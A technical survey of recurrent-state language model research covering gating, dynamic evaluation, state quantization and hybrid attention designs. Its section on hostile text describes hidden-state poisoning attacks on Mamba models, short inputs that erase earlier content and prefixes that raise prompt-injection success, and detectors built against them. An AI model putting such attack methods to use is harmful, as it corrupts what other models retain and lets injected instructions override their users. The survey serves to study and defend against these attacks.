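*Gating is Weighting* (Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2025) examines prompts that mix several tasks, some more closely related to the final question than others. It shows that one layer of gated linear attention can perform a step of gradient descent in which each example has its own weight. An example's weight is the product of all the gates after it, so if the gates are single numbers between 0 and 1, an older example can never have more weight than a newer one. If a prompt contains ten examples from contracts, then ten from computer code, then a question about contracts, the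 best the gates can do is keep all twenty examples at full strength. To favour the contracts, the layer would have to write the code examples weakly into its state before it processes the question that makes them irrelevant.

Tasks can also drift gradually. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, let the vector w in a linear regression problem change at every example:

wᵢ = γwᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ

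where eᵢ is random noise. If γ is 0.99 and the noise keeps the typical size of w constant, the vector from 100 examples ago has a correlation of only 0.37 with the current one. An old example therefore says less about the current rule, yet without decay it contributes as much to the state as a new one. Qin and colleagues prove that linear attention with a decay factor has lower training and test error than linear attention without one in this setting, and their experiments support the result. Their analysis uses one fixed decay factor and steady drift, so it does not show whether a trained gate would respond correctly to a sudden change.

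No study appears to have directly tested how decay gates respond to topic changes in ordinary text. One could join two unrelated documents and measure how much the old content interferes by comparing the model's loss on the second document when the state carries over with its loss when the state is reset to zero. Asking the model about the first document after it has read the second would then show what the gate has deleted.

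The closest experiment with real text, from 2024, changes the weights of full-attention models rather than a decay gate. Rannen-Triki and colleagues joined their 100 test books into one stream of 11.8 million tokens and continued training the model as it processed the text. The total loss was 26.73 million nats without updates, 26.38 million with updates throughout the stream, and 26.20 million with updates and a return to the starting weights at each new book. Carrying the changes across books therefore reduced the loss by about a third less than resetting did. At the start of a new book, the continuously updated model often did worse than one that had never adapted, because it had specialized in the previous books. It often took thousands of tokens to show a clear advantage.

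A delta-rule state could suffer in the same way, but the comparison is loose because these weight updates had no equivalent of a decay gate. The experimenters also knew where each book began, and they left automatic detection of reset points to future work.

### Earlier results on new domains

Dynamic evaluation also indicates how much a model can gain from adapting to a new domain. Rannen-Triki and colleagues pretrained their models on web text and varied the size of the shift by fine-tuning them on zero to 10,000 old books before the test. Without fine-tuning, updated models with a 512-token context gave better results for the same computation than those with a 2,048-token context. After enough fine-tuning, the longer context gave better results. When the domain was new, updating the weights apparently helped more than attending to extra text. Updates still helped after extensive fine-tuning,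 which suggests that they also capture features of individual books.

*Reconsidering the Past* (Yoshida and Gimpel, 2021) applied the same idea to a model's state, taking gradient steps on the cached vectors of full-attention models while leaving the weights unchanged. The method scores a window of 10 to 25 tokens, then changes the cached vectors so that the model would have predicted those tokens better, and uses the changed cache to predict the next window. In the sentence "The old man the boat," for example, a left-to-right model computes the vector for "man" before it reaches the words that show "man" is a verb. A later gradient step can correct that vector.

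The gain was largest outside the training domain. A Transformer-XL model trained on Wikipedia improved from a perplexity of 22.4 to 21.7 on Wikipedia text and from 164.2 to 145.7 on old books. However, the model replaced the many words missing from its vocabulary with a single marker, so the gradient steps may have partly taught it how often that marker appears in old books. GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, whose vocabulary has no such gaps, did not improve on the test books (26.5 with and without the gradient steps), although its perplexity on a separate validation set fell from 26.7 to 25.1.

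Yoshida and Gimpel also tested classification from a few examples in the prompt. With eight examples, one gradient step per window raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 58.4% to 70.2% on film-review sentiment and from 63.3% to 68.5% on news topics. With two or four news examples, accuracy fell slightly. Dynamic evaluation was about five times slower. It did not clearly help on the reviews and did much worse on the news, perhaps because such short prompts contain too little text for updating all the weights. These results show that changing a state can help a model adapt without changing its weights, but they do not establish the same benefit for a delta-rule state, whose writes follow a different loss and come from a rule learned in outer training.

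### Gradient steps on current models

Saka (October 2026) applied dynamic evaluation to open models in current use, including two hybrids that combine Gated DeltaNet layers with full attention. The texts were books, up to 32,000 tokens each, and US court opinions. Each model took one gradient step per chunk (128 tokens for books, 256 for court opinions), updating feedforward matrices in the last quarter of its blocks. These matrices returned to their pretrained values for each new document. Each model could attend to only the previous 2,048 tokens. The table gives the results at each model's best learning rate.

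| Model | Type | Documents | Reduction in loss (nats per token) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | full attention | 98 books | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | full attention | 20 books | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | full attention | 20 books | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | hybrid | 20 books | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | hybrid | 10 books | 0.019 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | full attention | 100 opinions | 0.152 | 7% |
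| Qwen3-4B | full attention | 100 opinions | 0.143 | 7% |

The loss fell on every document in the table, but it fell very little for the hybrids. Two diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and have no recurrent state, improved by 8% and 20% on books after Saka lowered the learning rate and limited the size of each update. These percentages are for a different loss, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

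The gradient steps lowered the loss much more than attending to more of the book did. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats with a 2,048-token window, 3.091 with all the preceding text (up to 32,000 tokens), and 2.922 with the short window and gradient steps. Saka concludes that the steps shift the model's predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style. Tests on the same model support the view that this happens near the output. Updating the last quarter of the blocks lowered the loss by 0.219 nats and updating the middle quarter lowered it by 0.182, while updating the first quarter raised it by 0.032. Larger updates on surprising tokens did not help, and four steps per chunk were worse than one.

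The updates did not store facts that the model could retrieve. Saka compared the model's answers when it was given the full document, only the last 2,048 tokens, and those same tokens after gradient steps on the whole document. The figures are the percentages of correct answers, in that order.

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B (hybrid) | Qwen3-4B (full attention) |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 87 / 40 / 38 | 84 / 32 / 31 |
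| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 67 / 23 / 23 | 39 / 11 / 12 |
| LongBench-v2, long-document questions | 64 / 42 / 44 | not tested |
| Subject area of a Supreme Court case | 65 / 40 / 40 | 57 / 53 / 53 |
| ContractNLI, claims about contracts | 69 / 61 / 60 | 54 / 54 / 56 |
| Completing a legal citation | 25 / 21 / 20 | 15 / 11 / 11 |

Removing most of the document usually lowered accuracy, and the gradient steps recovered essentially none of the loss. The small gain on LongBench-v2 shrank from 5 points in a first run with 60 questions to 1.3 points with 149. Saka counts eight benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. Those two don't test whether the updates can recover missing text, because the passages remained in the prompt when the model answered. They show only that the updates didn't improve accuracy when the model could read the passages.

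Storing a fact in the weights took much stronger training. After one training step on a new fact, Qwen3-4B answered a rephrased question about it correctly in 3% of cases, the same as before. Twenty passes at a high learning rate raised this to 50%, and to 100% when the question matched the wording of the training text. But after the model learned 30 facts in sequence this way, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient scoring gave 72%. Saka had better results storing a rule for classifying examples. Saka added small matrices to the model and trained them to reproduce the judgements it made with the rule in its prompt. The model then performed nearly as well without the rule in its prompt, and lost little of its other abilities.

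### Does the hybrid's state already do the adapting?

Saka attributes the small gain in hybrids to their Gated DeltaNet layers, whose states already adapt to the text. Model size is an unlikely cause, since hybrids with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters both gained little. A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference either. At a rate of 0.01, the weights of the smaller hybrid, Qwen3.5-4B, moved five times as far as those of Qwen3-4B (1.0% against 0.2%), and its predictions got worse. But at lower rates its weights moved by 0.12% and 0.32%, on either side of Qwen3-4B's figure, and it still gained only 0.012 nats. The evidence is less certain for the larger hybrid, whose gain was still rising at the highest rate tested.

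If the state supplies the missing adaptation, the hybrid should also predict better before any gradient steps. The reported percentages suggest that it does, since they imply a starting loss of roughly 2.4 nats for Qwen3.5-4B and 2.8 for Qwen3-4B. However, rounding makes the first figure uncertain by several tenths of a nat, and better training would also lower the starting loss. Saka describes the two models as sharing a tokenizer, size and training generation, but they are separate releases and may differ in training data and method. The test books are also old and freely available, and a model that had learned more of them in training would gain less from adapting to them, whatever its architecture.

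The experiment's design raises a more specific problem for the idea that the hybrid's recurrent state made gradient steps unnecessary. For each chunk, the program recomputed the 2,048-token window from the beginning, without a cache, so the state apparently contained nothing from earlier in the book. In Qwen3-1.7B, the benefit of gradient steps grew from 0.13 nats in the first tenth of a book to 0.24 in the last, presumably because the weights accumulated information from text outside the window, which the hybrid's state couldn't contain. The state could make gradient steps unnecessary only if the window already contained nearly everything useful about the book's style and vocabulary, and if the hybrid used that information much better than full attention did.

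The theoretical argument is also incomplete. Saka cites the linear-attention theorem of Liu, Elflein and colleagues, but that theorem concerns layers that fit values to keys. Dynamic evaluation changes feedforward matrices to reduce the next-token loss, so the theorem is no reason to expect the two kinds of update to store the same information. Saka also compared update locations only in Qwen3-1.7B, so the last quarter of the blocks may simply be a poor place to update a hybrid.

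The measurements are good evidence that this method of adaptation helps these two hybrids little on books. The hybrids were not tested on court opinions, and the cause of the difference is still unknown. A fairer comparison would use models that differ only in architecture, such as the matched transformer and Gated DeltaNet that Tang and colleagues trained. If gradient steps helped only the transformer, the state would be a much more likely explanation.

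### Adding a memory to a frozen model

The weights in Saka's gradient steps had never been trained to work with such updates. Adding a module designed as a memory does not necessarily solve this problem. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version of Titans and trained it to fill in hidden words in news articles. They then froze the surrounding transformer and continued to update only the memory, using the memory's own loss for associating keys with values. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly reduced it.

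The memory had helped during joint training, where removing it lowered accuracy from 5.5% to 5.2%. Di Nepi and colleagues suggest that the later updates failed because the frozen projections no longer matched the changing memory. This agrees with the evidence that outer training has to prepare a model for its inner updates. However, the models were very weak, and the test articles came from the same news collection as the training articles, so the memory had little new to adapt to. The experiment also made many passes over a collection, which differs from updating a state once while reading a document.

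The Neuromodulated Delta Adapter, which Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuromodulated Delta Adapters*, present, prepares the connection in advance. It inserts small delta-rule memories, with 64-entry keys, between the layers of a frozen transformer. Outer training fits the projections into and out of each memory, as well as a gate g that controls its writes:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(g ⊙ e)kᵀ, with e = v − Sₜ₋₁k

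Unlike the write strength in Gated DeltaNet, this gate depends on the error e as well as the current input. The adapter can therefore learn to write strongly when the memory's prediction error should be corrected, and weakly when the input looks like noise.

Zhang and Deng report that their adapter improved translation and performance on long books. In translation from English to Yoruba, the original model scored 1.8 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the adapter scored 17.4. An ordinary adapter with fixed weights scored 16.5, and TENT, which adjusts a model during testing to make its predictions more confident, scored 14.2. On books, the adapter lowered perplexity at 8,000 tokens from 43.9 to 36.9 and retrieved 94% of definitions planted in the text. The original model retrieved none, but it could attend to only 2,048 tokens.

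Zhang and Deng also carried the adapter's state through a stream of news, Bible and medical text, which makes this one of the few tests of a delta-rule memory across changes of domain. Their measure of forgetting was −0.8 for this adapter and −3.2 for the ordinary adapter. But the ordinary adapter's weights do not change during inference, so it can't forget anything during the stream. Its score makes sense only if they fine-tuned it on the domains one after another, and they do not say whether they did.

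The paper has other inconsistencies. The abstract gives 0.9 points as the lead over TENT, but the results give it as the lead over the fixed adapter on Yoruba. In one comparison, the memory diverges when every gate is set to 1 but stays stable when the gate is removed, although the equation gives the same update in both cases. The claim that the error-dependent gate prevents instability therefore needs an independent test. For changes of domain, that test should report scores for each domain and include a run that resets the state at every switch, to show whether keeping the old content helped or hurt performance.

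## Numerical error and hostile text in the state

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the state a model carries forward is always slightly wrong. *Low-Bit GDN Recurrent-State Quantization* (2026) points out that the state, unlike an entry in an attention cache, feeds into the next update and can pass its errors on. Over a long text, the damage depends on whether the layer removes errors as fast as new ones arrive.

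### When an error fades

Suppose two copies of a Gated DeltaNet layer read the same text, and the state of one differs from the exact state by an error matrix E. Both copies receive the same keys, values and gates, so the new write βvkᵀ is identical in both and cancels when we subtract one state from the other. What remains is

Eₜ = αEₜ₋₁(I − βkkᵀ) + εₜ

where εₜ is any new error at this step. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, derive this equation and a similar one for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The old error passes through the same transition matrix as the old content. If the key has length one, the part of the error along k shrinks by a factor of α(1 − β), and the part at right angles to k shrinks by α alone. A later write with a similar key therefore removes most of an error, while an error in a direction that no later key touches depends entirely on decay.

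In the two-number example, suppose the state is wrong by (0.1, 0), there is no decay, and β = 1. A write at k₁ = (1, 0) removes the error. A write at k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) changes the error to (0.064, −0.048), which reduces its length from 0.1 to 0.08. A write at (0, 1) leaves it unchanged.

If every token adds a random error of the same size, the total error levels off once the layer removes as much error as each token adds. With α = 0.9999 and no overwriting, it levels off at about 71 times the size of a single error. If the layer also overwrites with β = 0.45 at random 128-entry keys, that falls to about 13 times. Trained keys are not random, so errors may still build up in directions that the keys do not cover.

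Yao and colleagues prove that the transitions of Gated DeltaNet and KDA cannot amplify the state and therefore cannot enlarge an error in it. But the proof assumes that the copies of the state with and without the error receive the same inputs, so it covers a single layer but not a whole model. In a full model, an error in one layer's output changes the keys, values and gates of the layers above it. During generation, it may also change the next token, after which the two copies receive different text.

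Gated DeltaNet-2 lacks even this guarantee because of its erase gate, and *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that this causes failures in practice. They trained models on sequences of 64,000 tokens, and the loss became undefined in 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 post-training runs. In one failed run, the state overflowed at token 52,736. When they replayed that sequence with every write after the first 64 tokens set to zero, the state of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA shrank. Another run finished normally although one entry of its state had reached about 3 × 10³⁶, so the training loss is a poor warning sign of overflow. Their remedy applies the erase gate equally to reading and correcting, which restores the guarantee.

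### Gated DeltaNet at 4 bits

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Developers who compressed Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid with 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 full-attention layers, at first kept the Gated DeltaNet layers at 8 or 16 bits, apparently because they feared that errors would accumulate in the state. Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), in *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, tested this by converting all 496 linear layers, including those that compute the gates, to NVFP4. This format uses 4 bits per number and a shared scale for each block of 16 numbers. They quantized the weights and the activations (the numbers that enter each layer), but not the stored state. The model averaged 85.1% on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, compared with 85.6% at 16 bits.

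To measure the error in the state, the researchers recorded the inputs to Gated DeltaNet layers while the 16-bit model read long documents. They then ran five of these layers in 32-bit arithmetic, with and without the 4-bit rounding errors. The state error did not accumulate. It was 13.0% at token 256, 12.3% at token 32,768, and typically 12.6% in between. These runs leave out errors passed up from lower layers, but the complete model's loss includes them and also shows no accumulation. Quantization raised the loss by 0.081 nats per token in the first half of a 32,000-token window and by 0.011 in the second half.

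In another run, Kozyrev and Maiboroda changed the state once, by 1%, at token 1,024. The disturbance fell to 37% of its original size after 80 to 1,382 tokens, depending on the layer, and to a tenth after about 2,200 to 2,900. They attribute this mainly to overwriting, because decay alone would have taken longer. The layers' average decay horizons, calculated as 1/(1 − α), were between 1,900 and 62,000 tokens.

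That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a few gates very close to 1 can dominate an average horizon. Two tokens with gates of 0.9999 and 0.7 have an average horizon of about 5,000 tokens, yet together they shrink the state by 30%. The average gate in these layers was only 0.862, and the two layers with the longest horizons also kept the disturbance longest. The study did not include a run without the delta rule's subtraction, which would have separated the effect of gate decay from that of overwriting. The random-key calculation makes overwriting a plausible cause of the early fall. At the measured average β of 0.447, overwriting alone would reduce an error to 37% in about 370 tokens and to 10% in about 850. The second figure is much sooner than in the experiment, so part of the disturbance probably lay in directions that later keys seldom reached.

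The state was much more sensitive to artificial noise in α than in β. Multiplying α by random noise of 0.1% produced a state error of 22%, while noise of 1% on β produced an error of only 0.4%. A small relative change in α matters when α is close to 1. A gate of 0.9999 takes about 6,900 tokens to halve old content, but lowering it by 0.1%, to 0.9989, cuts this to 630. An error in β makes one correction slightly too large or too small, but the next write at a similar key corrects the rest because it is computed from the current state.

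Rounding the layer that computes α to 4 bits caused a state error of only 3.6% because the model computes a decay rate first and then takes an exponential to get α. The rounding changes the rate by about 7.5%, which moves an α of 0.9999 by less than 0.00001. Kozyrev and Maiboroda warn that models that compute their decay differently may lack this protection.

A fault they found in the serving software also shows that perplexity can be a misleading test of the state. The software had applied the wrong scales to the gate weights. The faulty model scored 80.8% on a mathematics competition and the repaired model scored 86.7%, but the faulty model had far better perplexity at 32,000 tokens (6.86 versus 10.84). According to them, the faulty gates made the state keep everything, which happened to help on the Wikipedia test text.

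### Rounding the state itself

Rounding the stored state gives different results. Each user's conversation needs its own state, so a server that handles many conversations can save a lot of memory by compressing these states. Yao and colleagues rounded the state after every generated token and measured average accuracy on seven tests that allow answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

| Storage of the state | Qwen3.8-27B | Kimi Linear, 48B |
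|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 80.6% | 61.5% |
| 8 bits, simple rounding | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| 6 bits, simple rounding | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| 4 bits, simple rounding | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| STEPQuant, about 6.3 bits | 80.6% | 61.5% |
| STEPQuant, about 4.5 bits | 80.5% | 58.5% |

This is consistent with the 4-bit study. When only weights and activations are rounded, errors in keys and values enter the state through new writes. Rounding the state itself adds error to the whole matrix at every token, including directions that hold old content and that later keys may not revisit. In Qwen3.8-27B at 6 bits, heads whose gates kept content longer had larger errors (rank correlation about 0.80 across 2,304 heads).

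STEPQuant gives more bits to long-lived heads and fits separate scales to the rows and columns of each state. At the 4-bit setting, the separate scales contributed most. On three of the tests, simple rounding scored 4%, extra bits for selected heads alone 13%, separate scales alone 74%, and the full method 85%. Much of the damage from simple rounding therefore came from its coarseness, and the remaining errors mattered more because they persisted.

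### The same erasure removes facts

The update shrinks stored facts and their errors together. If a layer stores a value under k with an error of 5%, later writes at overlapping keys shrink the value and its error by the same factor, so the error is still 5% of the value. Only a new write of the correct value at k can remove the error and keep the fact, and this requires the text to repeat the fact.

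A flat error curve therefore doesn't show that a state remembers well, since a layer that discarded its state every ten tokens would also have one. If the slow weights protect a rare fact from decay and overwriting, any error in the fact's direction lasts as long as the fact does. The quantized Qwen model found every hidden item in texts of 64,000 tokens, but its 16 attention layers may have done this without the state.

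### Short inputs that make Mamba lose information

An attacker can choose text that changes the keys, values and gates. The guarantee requires two copies to receive identical inputs, so it does not apply while the model reads this text. After the hostile text ends, the difference it made to the state may fade under ordinary writes. The fading does not restore lost facts, because the affected and unaffected states become alike only as both lose their older content.

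The direct evidence on such attacks comes from Mamba, Mamba-2 and hybrids built from them. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that short inputs can make these models lose information they read earlier. In their test, the model reads a research paper's abstract, then one of seven hostile inputs, then six unrelated abstracts. It then answers true-or-false questions about the first abstract. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it answered every question correctly.

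| Model | Type | Score without hostile input | Scores with the seven inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | Mamba | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Pythia-2.8B | transformer | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| SmolLM3-3B | transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Mamba hybrid | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | Mamba-2 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.00 |

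(The last two rows come from prompts that also reminded the model to concentrate on the first abstract.)

Mamba's average score fell by 62%, but the score started low, so accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%. Five of the seven inputs had a statistically significant effect. Results for Mamba-2 on these inputs were mixed, although a targeted search found others that reduced its accuracy to chance.

Pythia has the same size and training data as Mamba, but it already scored close to chance, so its score could not fall much. SmolLM3 makes the contrast with transformers more convincing because its score had room to fall but stayed near perfect. However, SmolLM3 had been trained to follow instructions and Mamba had not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no open instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size.

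The evidence on hybrids is less clear. None of the seven inputs affected Jamba, and only one clearly lowered Nemotron's score. An optimized input reduced Jamba to guessing, but it did the same to Pythia, a transformer, so the result does not show a weakness specific to recurrent states. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the optimized input.

Le Mercier and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that the model wrongly follows. Adding a hostile prefix raised the injections' success rate from 49% to 74% for the hybrid Jamba and from 40% to 51% for a Llama transformer with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 27% to 17% for a Llama with 70 billion parameters. They regard these results as evidence that damage to the state makes hybrids easier to manipulate. But a different prefix raised the larger Llama's rate from 27% to 40%, about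 the same relative increase as in Jamba (49% to 71%). The prefixes can evidently raise the success rate in models without a recurrent state, and the experiment did not measure how much of Jamba's increase came from its state.

### Detecting hostile inputs

Two detectors look inside a Mamba-type model for signs of an attack. Their results are given as F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect detector scores 100%.

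In *CLASP*, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026) run a Mamba model over a document before the main model reads it, and a classifier uses Mamba's activations to label each token as hostile or not. They tested this on 2,483 résumés, each in a clean version, a version with hostile insertions and a version with harmless insertions in the same places. The F1 score was 95.9% for individual tokens and 99.3% for whole documents. When they left one group of similar hostile inputs out of training and tested on that group, the document score averaged 91.6% across groups and was 82.2% for the hardest one.

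A third of the test documents were hostile, which is probably far more than in real use. Judging from the reported figures, CLASP flagged about 9% of harmless documents in the hardest group. If only one résumé in a hundred were hostile, roughly 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. CLASP has not been tested on other kinds of document or against an attacker who knows how it works.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) presents a detector for hostile prompts that tracks the largest share of old content that any channel of the state retains at each token, and combines measurements from all layers. The detector had an F1 score of 96.1% with a 130-million-parameter Mamba on 500 prompts, half of them hostile. Its score was 84.2% on 200 prompts against an attacker who knew which measurements it used. With Zamba2-2.7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, its score was 89.1% on 250 prompts.

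These scores need independent confirmation. The hostile prompts in the main test were shuffled words, and average retention in the monitored layer was almost the same for them (0.9090) as for normal text (0.9086). A simpler version of the detector that used only this layer raised a false alarm on 67% of normal prompts. The full detector may therefore have learned to recognize shuffled text instead of memory loss. Bonetto also reports that the undisturbed model solved 61% of school mathematics problems, which is implausibly high for a model of this size.

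### The missing test of delta-rule models

There appears to be no published test of such inputs on a delta-rule model, and Le Mercier and colleagues leave architectures other than Mamba and Mamba-2 to future work. The Mamba results can't establish whether delta-rule models are vulnerable or robust, because a delta-rule layer has a different update rule and its response to hostile text depends on what its slow weights learned.

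The existing detectors may not transfer either. CLASP was trained on Mamba's activations. In Gated DeltaNet, the best-preserved direction of the state keeps a fraction α of its old content at each token, whatever the value of β. A monitor like SpectralGuard could therefore detect a gate that suddenly closes but would miss facts that disappear through a series of overwrites.

A useful test would compare a Gated DeltaNet model with a transformer trained on the same data, and give both models harmless insertions of the same length as the hostile ones as a control. Both models would need to answer well without any insertion, because accuracy that is already at chance has little room to fall.

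## Hybrid models and how to tell what the state contributed

The largest models that use the delta rule also contain attention layers, so a test of the whole model does not directly test its state. Developers mix the two kinds of layer to save memory while keeping attention's precise recall. If only one layer in four uses full attention, the cache is about a quarter as large as if every layer did.

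### Three recurrent layers for each attention layer

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the team's newest design, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token. Three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth originally used full attention. Late in pretraining, the team replaced full attention with a sparse version that scores blocks of text and attends only to the highest-scoring ones. The earlier Qwen3.5 models have the same ratio. The 4-billion-parameter version, for example, has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers (*dQwen3.5*, 2026).

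Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3 on the Kimi website as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that is built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and accepts a million tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers, also a ratio of about three to one. K3.1 Pro, a successor whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, keeps the 69 KDA layers but switches the other 24 to sparse attention. So in the newest models of both families, attention can miss a fact too, if the selection step skips the tokens that contain it.

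The Qwen Team compared three models with 25 billion parameters, trained on 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, and the two hybrids used it in every fourth layer. In the remaining layers, one hybrid used Gated DeltaNet and the other used sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 128 tokens. Average scores on nine benchmarks were 49.9% for full attention, 51.2% for the sliding-window hybrid and 53.8% for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. The team notes that these results do not show which component caused each improvement. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, so they also provide little evidence about recall from long texts, for which the team considers the attention layers particularly important.

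### Retrieval with and without attention

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested Gated DeltaNet-2, their layer with separate gates for erasing and writing, both alone and in a hybrid. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,000 tokens. Unlike the Qwen and Kimi designs, their hybrid follows every recurrent layer with attention over a sliding window of 2,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of hidden items that they report each model found.

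| Hidden item and text length | Gated DeltaNet alone | Gated DeltaNet-2 alone | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Gated DeltaNet-2 hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, 4,000 tokens | 100.0 | 100.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |
| Passkey, 8,000 tokens | 97.6 | 97.8 | 22.4 | 27.4 |
| Number, 4,000 tokens | 87.2 | 93.0 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| Number, 8,000 tokens | 32.0 | 39.2 | 25.6 | 29.2 |
| Value that is hard to compress, 2,000 tokens | 54.2 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 99.0 |
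| Value that is hard to compress, 4,000 tokens | 60.6 | 31.8 | 47.2 | 55.6 |
| One of several keys, 2,000 tokens | 37.0 | 51.4 | 78.4 | 84.6 |
| One of several keys, 4,000 tokens | 27.8 | 37.8 | 44.8 | 48.0 |

At 2,000 tokens, where the window covers essentially the whole text, attention helps most when keys compete or values are hard to compress. On longer texts, the hybrids often do worse than the same recurrent layers alone. If the passkey is equally likely to be anywhere, a 2,000-token window at the end of the text contains it in half of the 4,000-token texts and a quarter of the 8,000-token ones. Six hybrids with different recurrent layers scored close to those fractions, with 47% to 55% at 4,000 tokens and 22% to 27% at 8,000.

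We would expect this result if the hybrids found the passkey when it was inside the attention window and guessed when it wasn't. The recurrent layer can evidently learn to keep a passkey for 8,000 tokens, but it seems not to have done so in the hybrid, perhaps because attention already supplied the answer for much of the training text. However, the results could fit this explanation partly by coincidence. A transformer in the same comparison found the passkey in only 51.2% of 4,000-token texts and in none of the 8,000-token texts, so attention trained at this scale may have had trouble with these lengths for reasons other than the limited window.

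Across six tests using real documents and questions, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 29.88% alone and 42.28% as a hybrid, compared with 28.09% and 39.11% for Gated DeltaNet. The transformer averaged 38.07%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues cut the inputs to 2,000 tokens, the length of the attention window, so attention could in principle read everything. Adding attention helped most where the answer had to be copied exactly. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 54.7%. On TriviaQA, a question-answering test, it rose only from 61.4% to 62.4%, and on DROP the hybrid still answered just 23.7% of questions correctly.

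Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained larger models, with 31.6 billion parameters and a few full-attention layers, and varied only the recurrent layer. The average score across general knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense was 60.1% with Mamba-2, 61.3% with KDA and 62.7% with Gated DeltaNet-2, and mathematics improved most. A better recurrent layer therefore still helps when attention layers have access to the whole context. But improvement in these categories doesn't show that the state stored facts for later retrieval.

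### Removing the state or hiding the text

Suppose a hybrid model reads an access code on page one and repeats it correctly on page fifty. The attention cache still contains the code, so the model might have given the same answer even if every recurrent state had lost the code. Experiments with gradient steps and hostile inputs on hybrids leave the same doubt about what the state contributed. To resolve that doubt, an experimenter has to change what one component can supply and leave the other unchanged.

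One option is to freeze the state while the model reads the sentence with the code. If the model still answers correctly, the state didn't need to hold the code. A failure is harder to interpret, because a frozen state also misses everything else in that sentence. Attention layers higher up compute their keys and values from the outputs of the recurrent layers, so freezing the state can also damage the cache. A fair control would freeze the state for an equally long passage that doesn't contain the code.

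Another option is to let the model read the context normally and then delete either the state or the cache before the question. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up values in a small dictionary or items in a list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy was zero even for very short dictionaries and lists, so limited capacity alone does not explain the failure.

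The result reversed when the models were told to answer in a particular language. They kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, a model told to answer in French could name French as the requested language, but it did so in English.

The state also retained some information about the words in a list. When the models had only the state, they tended to wrongly accept "sleep" as a listed word after a list of words such as "bed," "pillow" and "dream," and "sunlight" after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight." When they had only the cache, they rejected both. The states appear to have kept the topic and parts of the words, but not which parts belonged together.

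But deleting a component can exaggerate its importance. The model was never trained with a full cache and an empty state, and Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch could cause some of the collapse. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 keeps both a state matrix and a short record of recent inputs for its convolution. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) points out that this record affects both what the layer reads and what it writes. Deleting the record together with the matrix therefore removes stored content and also changes how the layer processes the first words of the question.

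Retrieval may also need both components even if only one contains the fact. The title of *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) states that linear attention "builds the query" in hybrids. If attention uses that query to find the code in its cache, zeroing the recurrent layers' output would make retrieval fail even though their states never held the code. Conversely, a recurrent state might hold the code but need an attention layer to compute the right query, so deleting the cache could wrongly suggest that the state lacked the code.

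*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5. Removing attention raised the loss more on questions that required recall, while removing the recurrent layers raised it more on books. Loss on books is again a poor measure of whether the state can return a particular fact.

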